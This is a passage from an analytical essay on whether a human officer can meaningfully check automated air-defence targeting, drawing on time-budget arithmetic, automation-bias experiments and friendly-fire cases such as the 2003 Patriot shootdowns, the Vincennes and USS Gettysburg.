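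A cruder test can catch some of these errors. The system could refer to a person any track faster than 80 metres a second or above a certain height, whatever the classifier has called it. This would protect the transport, but it would also refer jet-powered drones, which leave the least time to respond. It would not protect a light aeroplane or a helicopter, since both can fly as low and as slowly as a drone.

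People on the ground are at risk even when the system identifies a drone correctly. A damaged drone can fall on houses with its explosives intact, and an interceptor that misses also falls to the ground. Losing a friendly drone can also be serious, because it may be carrying blood to a field hospital or watching the road ahead of a patrol. In peacetime, the drone may belong to a neighbouring state that has not attacked anyone. Shooting it down could start a crisis, so the decision to fire may belong to a government even though nobody is on board.

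## Whether a person can check the machine in the time available

An officer can stop a wrong shot only if there is time to look at the evidence and the officer uses that time to judge it. Some opponents of human approval argue that attacks arrive too fast for a person to check anything. Others argue that even a person with plenty of time will usually accept what the screen shows.

### The argument from speed

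The argument for removing approval has three premises:

1. An air attack leaves the defence only seconds to respond.
2. A person needs longer than that to approve a shot.
3. The machine identifies targets at least as well as a person does.

The conclusion is that the machine should fire without waiting for anyone.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) write in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army laboratory report, that faster threats require automatic data processing and that modern air-defence command is too complex for any other approach. They use this to argue for automating the work, which is compatible with keeping a person's final approval. They also warn that operators who become supervisors of a machine tend to lose track of the situation and lose their skills.

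"Only seconds" could mean 5 or 90, so the argument needs numbers.

### A time budget for one drone and for ten

Suppose that a radar detects a drone 15 kilometres from a base. The drone flies at 139 metres a second (500 km/h), and the defence must stop it at least 3 kilometres out. The time left for a person is

time for human decisions = (detection distance − stopping distance) ÷ speed − interceptor's flight time − time for tracking and identification

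The drone covers the 12 kilometres in 86 seconds. If the interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach it, and tracking and identification take 15, the officer has 31 seconds left. That is plenty of time to look at a camera picture and compare the track with a flight plan, but probably not enough to telephone an airfield.

If ten drones arrive together and one officer judges them one at a time, the officer has about 3 seconds for each, which is barely enough to read the label.

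| Change to the example | Seconds for human decisions | Seconds per drone if ten arrive together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 3.1 |
| Tracking and identification take 5 seconds instead of 15 | 41 | 4.1 |
| Two officers share the drones | 31 each | 6.3 |
| The radar detects the drones at 20 km | 67 | 6.7 |
| Detection at 20 km and two officers | 67 each | 13.5 |
| The drones fly at 50 metres a second | 185 | 18.5 |

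Each extra kilometre of detection distance adds 7 seconds. A second officer doubles the time per drone in theory, but somebody has to divide up the tracks, and each officer needs to know what the other is doing. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, mention an experiment in which shared displays, meant to help people working side by side, increased their workload and worsened their performance.

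Approving the drones as a group can save more time than either. The officer might spend 10 seconds confirming that nine of the tracks are flying in formation from enemy territory, which leaves 21 seconds for the one that doesn't fit. The risk, as before, is that the software has counted a friendly transport as part of the formation.

A force could also launch the interceptors first and require approval for the strike. If the officer can call an interceptor back until 5 seconds before impact, the officer gains 35 of the 40 seconds of flight to decide, and the total rises from 31 to 66 seconds. A mistaken launch then wastes only a flight, as long as the radio link works and the interceptor breaks off its attack unless it receives approval.

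The budget also shows when removing the person helps. A drone faster than 218 metres a second covers the 12 kilometres in less than the 55 seconds that the software and interceptor need, so it gets through even if nobody has to approve the shot. An officer who needs 10 seconds can approve a shot in time against a drone flying at up to 185 metres a second. Against a single drone, removing approval therefore helps only if the drone flies at between 185 and 218 metres a second. But an officer who needs 10 seconds for each of ten drones can approve all ten shots in time only if the drones fly at 77 metres a second or less. Speed is therefore a weak reason to remove approval when one fast drone attacks, but a much stronger one when ten attack at once.

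Even this assumes that 10 seconds is enough. Patriot crews get about 15 seconds to veto an automatic shot, which Cummings and colleagues consider too short to sort out false targets or check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly. They describe an experiment in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 cruise missiles in flight. Performance and situational awareness fell significantly with 16, although new targets appeared only every two or four minutes. Redirecting missiles is a different task from recognising aircraft, but the result makes it hard to believe that anyone could properly check ten tracks at 3 seconds each.

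### Why a less accurate person can still help

The premise about accuracy is often hard to test because a classifier's error rate changes with the weather, the background and the types of drone. Even if the premise is true, it doesn't follow that human approval should be removed.

In the earlier example of 100 tracks, the software was right 94 per cent of the time and flagged an average of 4.7 hostile tracks and 5.7 harmless ones. Suppose an officer who reviews the flagged tracks is right only 80 per cent of the time and makes mistakes independently of the software. The officer approves an average of 3.8 of the hostile tracks and 1.1 of the harmless ones. The share of shots aimed at hostile aircraft rises from 45 to 77 per cent, even though the officer is less accurate than the software.

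The officer prevents 4.6 wrong shots but also wrongly refuses 0.9 shots at attackers. Requiring approval therefore reduces overall harm if a wrong shot is more than about a fifth as bad as a missed attacker. Comparing the machine's results with and without the officer is more useful than comparing the machine with the officer.

This benefit disappears if the officer is too rushed to do better than guess. An officer who approves half the requests at random prevents half of the wrong shots and half of the right ones, so the share of shots that go to hostile aircraft stays at 45 per cent.

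### When approval adds nothing

The opposite argument is that an officer who sees only a symbol marked "hostile", and knows nothing else, cannot tell a bomber from a mislabelled transport. The officer's approval therefore cannot depend on which of them is there. Approving every request corrects none of the machine's errors. Refusing one request in five at random leaves 3.8 shots at hostile aircraft and 4.6 at harmless ones.

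The officer in the previous example also approved 3.8 shots at hostile aircraft, but only 1.1 at harmless ones. Independent evidence accounts for the whole difference. On this view, an approval based only on the machine's label is a formality that mainly gives the force someone to blame.

Approval can still be a meaningful check, because most officers know something beyond the label. They may know that the country is at peace, that a transport is due, or that the software has flagged forty tracks on a morning when nobody expects a raid. The argument does hold for consoles that hide the evidence and procedures that leave no time to examine it, both of which a force can change.

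Approval has another limit, because the officer receives requests only for tracks the system recommends engaging. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Approving a shot at the transport is an error of commission. If the software labels a hostile drone "bird", the officer receives no request and may fail to act, which would be an error of omission.

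### Experiments on following wrong advice

Experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested 18 people on a targeting task that involved pairing enemy units with friendly ones under time pressure. Some forms of automation only organised the information, while others recommended what to do. The automation was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

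Correct advice made people faster. When automation that was right 80 per cent of the time made a mistake, accuracy fell more with recommendations than with organised information, while mistakes by automation that was right 60 per cent of the time reduced accuracy with both. For an air-defence console, this favours a screen that sets out the IFF reply, the flight plan and the camera picture over one that shows only "engage track 41". The study had eighteen participants, too few to establish how large the difference would be in service.

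In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies of diagnostic aids, such as alarms, and estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time is worse than no aid. A later experiment by Bartlett and McCarley, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, was consistent with this estimate. Aids that were right 85 or 96 per cent of the time improved people's performance, but one that was right 60 per cent of the time did not.

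The 70 per cent figure refers to how often the aid is right overall. The classifier in the example of 100 tracks is right far more often than that, but most of its "hostile" flags are wrong. An aid can therefore help people on average and still be a poor basis for firing.

The largest experiment used a task closer to air defence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants compared the picture with a guide to wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They had 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst usually gave a recommendation, and they could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source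 as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

These figures count changes of mind, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The participants also found the task very hard. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 right, or 53 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Someone who is practically guessing has good reason to follow an extensively tested AI. The experiment is good evidence that a person's background affects how readily they take advice, but it is weaker evidence about trained observers who ignore what they can plainly see.

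### West Point cadets and air traffic controllers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) address part of that problem in a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, with 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for the comparison group.

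The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the guide. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Both figures probably understate the problem, because the totals behind them (516 and 1,592 trials) are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. A separate analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences such as age and practice score, put the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the others.

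The cadets' results allow a rough estimate of how many wrong shots such an officer would stop. Of the 5.7 harmless tracks that the software flags, an officer who recognises aircraft as well as the cadets did in practice would misjudge about 1.3 even without the software's influence. The officer would judge another 0.5 correctly at first but then defer to the software. The officer would stop the other 3.9 wrong shots, or about 70 per cent. On these figures, the officer's own mistakes cause more wrong approvals than automation bias does, so practice at recognising aircraft may help more than warnings about trusting machines.

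Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' better results, but the comparison can't establish this because the groups differed in other ways. They answered three years apart, the cadets were all from West Point while the comparison group came from nine countries, and 72 per cent of the cadets were men against 43 per cent of the comparison group. The cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after the statistical adjustment, but knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who made this error, so something about the cadets other than what they had learned about AI may explain the difference.

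Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the problem either. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, tested how well working controllers spotted aircraft on conflicting paths. Reliable automation helped them detect conflicts better and sooner than they did by hand. When the automation was imperfect, they performed significantly worse.

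### How far these results apply to an air-defence crew

Percentages from an experiment in which cadets looked at a drawing of a wing for 10 seconds may not apply to a crew in a real battery's command post. Crews train together for months, know their equipment and can talk to other units. They also know that a mistake could kill someone, which might make them more careful or just more frightened.

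Two features of the aircraft experiments probably made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in service. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation, but a crew usually sees the software's label as soon as the track appears. The advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas a good system in service might be right for weeks. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew may therefore catch a smaller share of a better classifier's mistakes, even though it makes fewer of them.

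For example, if improved software cuts the number of wrong flags from 100 to 20, and the share that the crew catches falls from 70 to 40 per cent, wrong shots still fall from 30 to 12. If the crew stops checking altogether, there are 20 wrong shots, but a force that assumed its crew would still catch 70 per cent would expect only six.

Results may not transfer between laboratories either. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams into five types of team, which differ in how members depend on one another, communicate and share roles. They question whether findings from one type apply to another. An officer who approves recommendations one at a time has little in common with a group that plans a defence together, even if researchers call both human-AI teams.

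### Ignoring good advice

Too little trust in the machine can be as dangerous as too much. If most alarms are false, people start to answer them late or ignore them, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In the example of 100 tracks, more than half the flags are wrong, so a crew would have good reason to become sceptical.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) separated the effects of false alarms and misses. Participants flew simulated drones while watching the ground and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Some had no automated alerts, and others had alerts that were always right. Two further groups had alerts that were right 60 per cent of the time, with mainly false alarms for one group and mainly misses for the other. False alarms made people slower to turn to the problem when an alert sounded. Misses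 made them look away from the ground to check the systems themselves.

A crew that has learned to distrust alerts may be slow to approve a shot at a real drone, and one that knows its software misses things will spend time searching the raw radar picture, which leaves less time for the approval requests on the screen. Either response could let an attacker through.

Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more harm. Some experiments have found false alarms worse overall, but Rovira and Parasuraman found a weak tendency for misses to be worse among air traffic controllers. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, on a cockpit display that warns of nearby aircraft, reports that setting the alarm to give four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy. That ratio may be far too high for a system that asks permission to fire, because an air-defence officer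 can't undo a shot fired in response to a false alarm, whereas a pilot can look and then carry on.

People also make poor use of aids that are nearly always right. Psychologists measure how well someone separates signals from noise with a number called *d′* ("d-prime"). A *d′* of 0 means guessing, and higher values mean fewer errors. If a person and an aid make independent errors, the best possible combination of their judgments has

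*d′* of the team = √(*d′* of the aid² + *d′* of the person²)

When both kinds of error are equally common, an aid with a *d′* of 3 is right about 93 per cent of the time and a person with a *d′* of 2 about 84 per cent. Together they could reach a *d′* of 3.6 and be right about 96 per cent of the time, which would nearly halve the aid's error rate.

McCarley (2020) gave people an aid with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 3 that also reported how certain it was. With the aid, they performed far below the ideal and close to the least efficient models he compared them with. Pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently than individuals combined theirs with the aid's. The participants mostly gave the aid too little weight, so requiring a person's approval can reduce accuracy even when that person is trying hard.

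The West Point study seems to show the same failure. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 45.1 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because the totals seem to include cases in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, although Kahn and colleagues describe counting only cases in which it contradicted that answer. Someone who was already right would then count as rejecting correct advice for keeping the same answer.

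### Long watches with little to do

The cadets' experiment lasted a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to test what happens on a quiet night shift. Norman Mackworth studied long watches for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, after radar operators began missing submarines towards the end of their shifts. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one double jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that.

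Air-defence crews can go for weeks between attacks, and automation takes away much of the work that used to keep them busy. Cummings and colleagues report that people usually perform best with a moderate workload and worse with too little or too much to do. An air-defence officer may go from too little to too much within a minute. In the time budget, that officer had 31 seconds from the moment the request appeared, but someone who has watched an empty screen for three hours may need some of those seconds to work out what is happening.

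Operators' skills also fade. An operator who rarely identifies an aircraft without help will probably be worse at noticing when the software has identified one wrongly. Hawley and colleagues note that supervising an automated system is a different job from operating a manual one, and that the army did not understand well how to train people for it.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most promising remedy is to give the officer evidence that doesn't come from the software's judgment. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations were less dependable. Oversimplified explanations and mentally demanding ones could both increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

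More evidence takes more time to read. Cummings and colleagues describe military users who tried two displays for assigning missiles to missions. The users found that the detailed display caused too much work, while the simpler, graphical one left out too much for them to understand the problem. An air-defence console should probably show the full evidence only for doubtful tracks, since an officer with 3 seconds for each of ten drones won't read it for all of them.

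Officers could also judge each aircraft before they see the software's label, as they might with the threat ranking. The aircraft experiments used this order throughout, so they can't show how much difference it makes. Judging first would also add several seconds per track.

People can make poor use of software's judgments even when it shows how certain it is. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, describes three experiments that presented an aid's judgments as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, or words combined with a position on a scale. The aid improved people's performance, but they used it very inefficiently in every format. In another of the thesis's studies, graded judgments worked no better than a plain yes or no.

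People do respond to some information about reliability. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested. A force might therefore do better to tell crews how the software performed in realistic tests, and which kinds of aircraft it failed on, than to add a percentage to every symbol. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiment does not show that such information improves people's decisions.

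One tested remedy for poor monitoring on long watches is to hand the task back to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people fly a simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants were poor at noticing when the automation failed, but they noticed significantly more failures after they had monitored the engines by hand for 10 minutes and the automation was back on. Cummings and colleagues similarly suggest switching the automation off for a set period every hour. Air defence crews could do this with recorded or simulated tracks, so that the base stays protected.

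Drills with planted errors give people practice at catching the machine's mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to diagnose faults in a simulated control system with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others. Because the experiment had so few participants, it is better evidence that such training makes people check more thoroughly than that it prevents wrong approvals.

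Planted errors would also let a force measure how well its own crews check. If an officer catches 16 of 20 false tracks in drills, the estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, with a typical error of about 9 percentage points. Commanders could then compare approval with veto using their own crews' results instead of an assumed figure. The drills would have to resemble real watches, with the errors rare and unannounced, because an officer who knows an exercise contains planted errors will look harder than usual.

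## What errors in combat show about human supervision

The best-documented mistakes in modern air defence involve Patriot and Aegis, which ran mostly on rules that engineers wrote. These systems sort aircraft by position, speed, electronic emissions and IFF reply, and when they fire by themselves, it is at tracks that meet preset criteria. Their errors therefore help show how people supervise automation, but are poor evidence of how accurately a trained classifier would identify an aircraft.

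Armed forces investigate when a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, but rarely when an officer correctly refuses to fire and the aircraft lands safely. Combat cases can therefore show how supervision fails, but they can't show how often it fails.

### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led a study of why Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units. In nine, the units successfully engaged ballistic missiles. In the other two, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

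Two of the eleven engagements were mistakes, a rate of 18 per cent, which the army considered unacceptable. But eleven engagements are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If each had the same independent chance of being a mistake, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The 18 per cent is also a share of shots, so it doesn't measure the risk to a Tornado crew, which depended on how many friendly aircraft flew past Patriot batteries unharmed.

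In the first incident, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals such as Patriot's own. The crew had less than 10 seconds to decide whether to fire, which the rules of engagement allowed in self-defence. The West Point cadets had about as long to judge an aircraft, but they could compare a picture of it with a guide, while the Patriot crew had radar data and the software's classification.

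It is less clear which mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was in. Hawley stresses the army's reliance on automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless the crew stop it. Kahn and colleagues write in their Georgetown University report on automation bias that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode, so they probably mean that a person approved the shot at the Tornado.

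After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby. The software could still decide to engage a track, but nothing could launch until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how the second shootdown happened under this arrangement:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the software reported as a ballistic missile.
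2. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries below him to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for a shot.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. As the interceptor neared its intended target, it began searching with its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, but there was an F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it.

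The officer who ordered the launchers made ready did not intend to order them to fire, but the order had that effect. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Hawley also doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

In Hawley's earlier account, Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a missile. In the later account, the track did not correspond to a real object, which calls for a different check. A false track cannot reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and a crew could easily take that silence as confirmation of a missile. Checking whether a sensor unaffected by the interference also detected the supposed missile would have been more useful.

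An army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and an obvious case of hindsight, because the crews in both incidents did what the army had trained them to do.

The army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a track, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This gave commanders the second look they had wanted from standby. It would probably have saved the F/A-18, because the launchers could have become ready without firing. The Tornado might still have been shot down, because a crew that believed Patriot's label for the aircraft would have consented.

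### The work that automation left to the crew

The study began with a question from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre. He wanted to know how to establish vigilance at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley's answer starts with the designers, who automated functions without considering the effect on the operators. The operators had to handle whatever the machine could not. Hawley writes that the army and its contractors paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train people for them, or how this affected the whole system's reliability.

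One of the operators' remaining tasks was to notice when Patriot had misclassified a track. A series of tests had already shown that it sometimes did. The army assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested that assumption. Software upgrades did not fully fix the misclassification, and instructors did not teach crews about it.

Training made this worse. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal to give to crews with such limited training. The army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and move them on before they became experts.

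Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation was reasonable for Safeguard, because the alternative to a fast response was a nuclear explosion. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are harder to classify. When the army first deployed Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed that policy when it began using Patriot against ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to direct each step. Anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War described near misses with friendly aircraft, but the army was impressed with the system and relied on automatic mode more afterwards.

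The mode also gave crews few points at which they could influence an engagement. They could not readily let Patriot deal with obvious missiles while they examined a doubtful track, so an operator who wanted more control over one track had to accept a slower response to all of them.

The diagnosis is more credible because Hawley set out much of it in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootdowns. A warrant officer on the army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But a warning that people trust automation too much would fit many possible accidents. Hawley says that researchers in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur, but very bad at predicting how many there will be or when.

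Most of the published case also comes from Hawley, so his several reports and articles count as one well-informed source. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, offers some independent support. It recommended giving Patriot operators more awareness and control of engagements, and training them on confusing scenarios that include surprises they haven't been briefed on.

His explanation fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. A tactical director who knew how his batteries were set would have given a different order. It is harder to say what an expert crew could have done about the Tornado in less than 10 seconds. Knowing that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile would have given them a reason to doubt the label, but they would still have had to risk their lives by holding fire.

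### Patriot, Aegis and the Vincennes

The navy's Aegis can do nearly everything that Patriot can, according to a function-by-function comparison by Kahn and colleagues. Both systems can identify tracks automatically or leave identification to the crew. They can pick out threats for a person to engage, or engage tracks that meet set criteria unless a person intervenes. Aegis also lets the crew switch on parts of the identification process separately, such as automatic IFF questions within a chosen area.

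The two services used these functions differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A navy training manual from 1991 warned that the IFF equipment might well be faulty and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply.

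The same passage of the manual tells crews to assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short and they receive no correct reply. Even a service that teaches its sailors to distrust the equipment can therefore treat a missing reply as proof that the contact is hostile.

After 2003 the army tested a new fire coordination centre in the Patriot battalion's command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre of a navy Aegis cruiser. According to Hawley, the change implied that two people in a van were no longer enough to run an engagement.

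Involving more people does not guarantee a better decision. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack was possible that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had struck the American warship USS Stark.

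Automation bias is a poor explanation for the Vincennes crew's error, because they disregarded correct data from a machine rather than following wrong advice from it. An officer who had accepted the displayed data without question would have had good reason to hold fire. Training people to be sceptical of automation helps only if they distrust it when it is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues' comparison shows that two services can use similar technology in very different ways, but it can't establish whose way is safer. There are only a few accidents to compare, and a battery crew facing ballistic missiles has a different task from a cruiser crew tracking an airliner as it climbs out of an airport.

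### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years after the Vincennes incident, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at aircraft that posed no threat. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It shot down one of the carrier's own F/A-18s, narrowly missed a second and targeted a third. The navy released its investigation in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the errors to insufficient joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that colleagues did not challenge a mistake firmly enough to stop it.

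TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the carrier's group. It did not take part in planning the attack that the carrier's aircraft made on 21 December against the Houthis, a rebel movement in Yemen. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* reports that the Houthis hit back sooner than the crew expected, and that the group spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones. Commanders then switched some of the strike aircraft to air defence. Marine Corps Times reports that this surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise his concern.

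Several sources of information about friendly aircraft were unreliable that night:

- Link 16, the data link on which aircraft report their position and identity, had worked badly for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening.
- The IFF system had intermittent faults. Sometimes it displayed old replies, and sometimes it did not display the coded military ones.
- The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
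- The radar aircraft overhead, an E-2D Hawkeye, had problems with its own radar.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in Gettysburg's combat information centre changed while the jets were on their way back, and that the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. A missing reply therefore looked to them like information about the aircraft, rather than a likely sign of trouble with the ship's equipment.

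Observers on the ship also believed, wrongly, that the carrier had already recovered all its aircraft. This made it much easier to discount later signs that the track was friendly. Under Bayes' rule, a crew that initially assigns zero probability to a track being friendly will still assign zero after any evidence, because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero.

The ship's screens showed the returning jets as "unknown" contacts, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT, Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s. The first was a tanker on its approach to the carrier. Its two crew members saw the launch and thought the missile was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them.

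Also at 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a contact that others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The second jet's pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The battle watch captain, who monitors the fight for the admiral, took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

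The two launches were about a minute apart. To prevent the second, someone on the carrier had to hear of the first, realise what had happened and contact the cruiser within that minute. Investigators still concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second launch, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The five minutes of silence are harder to excuse, because they left the third F/A-18 at risk after the warning. Gettysburg never fired at that aircraft, but the ship targeted three friendly jets, which suggests a shared cause, such as the faulty IFF or the belief that everyone had landed, rather than separate misjudgments.

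The investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They judged that the captain's decision was wrong given everything available to him. They wrote that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain his understanding of it.

Kevin Eyer, a retired navy captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account of who knew what in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it before the navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so it carries less weight than the investigation. He claims that one operator on Gettysburg received a valid IFF reply from the jet, but the ship then reduced its radar coverage, lost the aircraft and labelled it a hostile missile when it reappeared. By his account, a second operator recognised the jet from its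 radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. He also says that at least one person on the carrier reported over the air-defence radio that the aircraft was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act.

If Eyer is right, three people each had strong evidence that the aircraft was friendly, and none of it reached the person deciding whether to fire. The first part of his account is also a real case of a track losing its label when it disappears and returns.

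Eyer also describes a safeguard in which the ship automatically sends an IFF query before a launch and cannot fire at an aircraft that gives a valid coded reply. But this safeguard relied on the same IFF system as the crew did, so one fault could defeat both.

The captain decided to engage, so a person approved these shots. Asking another officer in the same room to confirm might have added little, since that officer would have looked at the same screens. Asking the carrier to confirm would have brought in different evidence, because people there were waiting for the jets to land.

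### When holding fire is the mistake

The US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026. According to a press report, a Kuwaiti pilot fired at them, but US Central Command's statement does not include that claim. A pilot has different sensors, different orders and a different view of the target from an officer at a missile console. If a pilot did fire, the losses are mainly evidence about how allied air forces share the locations of their aircraft. They would resemble the Patriot cases only if a ground crew had acted on a wrong label.

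A drone also killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, where the defence made the opposite error and failed to stop a real attacker. Whether automatic fire would have saved them depends on where the process failed. If the software had detected the drone but an officer had not yet approved firing, removing the approval step would have helped. If no sensor detected the drone, or the software labelled it harmless, a fully automatic system would have let it through too.

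Armed forces can also cause this kind of error by overcorrecting. After the F/A-18 was lost in 2003, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for the units to get permission. He considers it luck that the Iraqis fired no more of them at targets Patriot was defending. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

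A comparison of approval and veto should also count the nine successful engagements. By the earlier arithmetic, with nine hostile tracks for every two friendly ones, approval does less harm only if a wrong shot is more than 4.5 times as bad as a ballistic missile getting through. An army could reasonably decide that it is when the missile is heading for empty desert, and that it isn't when the missile is heading for a barracks. However, the arithmetic overestimates the officers, because it assumes that they judge correctly every request they don't neglect, and Hawley's complaint is that crews did not know how to.

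### The cases side by side

| Case | What the system showed | What a person could have known | Time | Would approval or veto have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A civilian aircraft climbing | The same, from the display | Minutes | A person decided to fire and misread the data |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | That Patriot had made such mistakes in tests, if the army had taught it | Under 10 seconds | Probably neither, unless the crew had a quick way to check |
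| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | That "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode | Very short | Approval, yes. A veto after launch, possibly |
| Gettysburg, first jet | An "unknown" contact | That friendly jets were landing and IFF was faulty | Enough, according to investigators | Approval was in place and failed. A veto from the carrier might have worked |
| Gettysburg, second jet | An "unknown" contact | That the first target was probably friendly | About a minute | A veto from the carrier, if it came at once |

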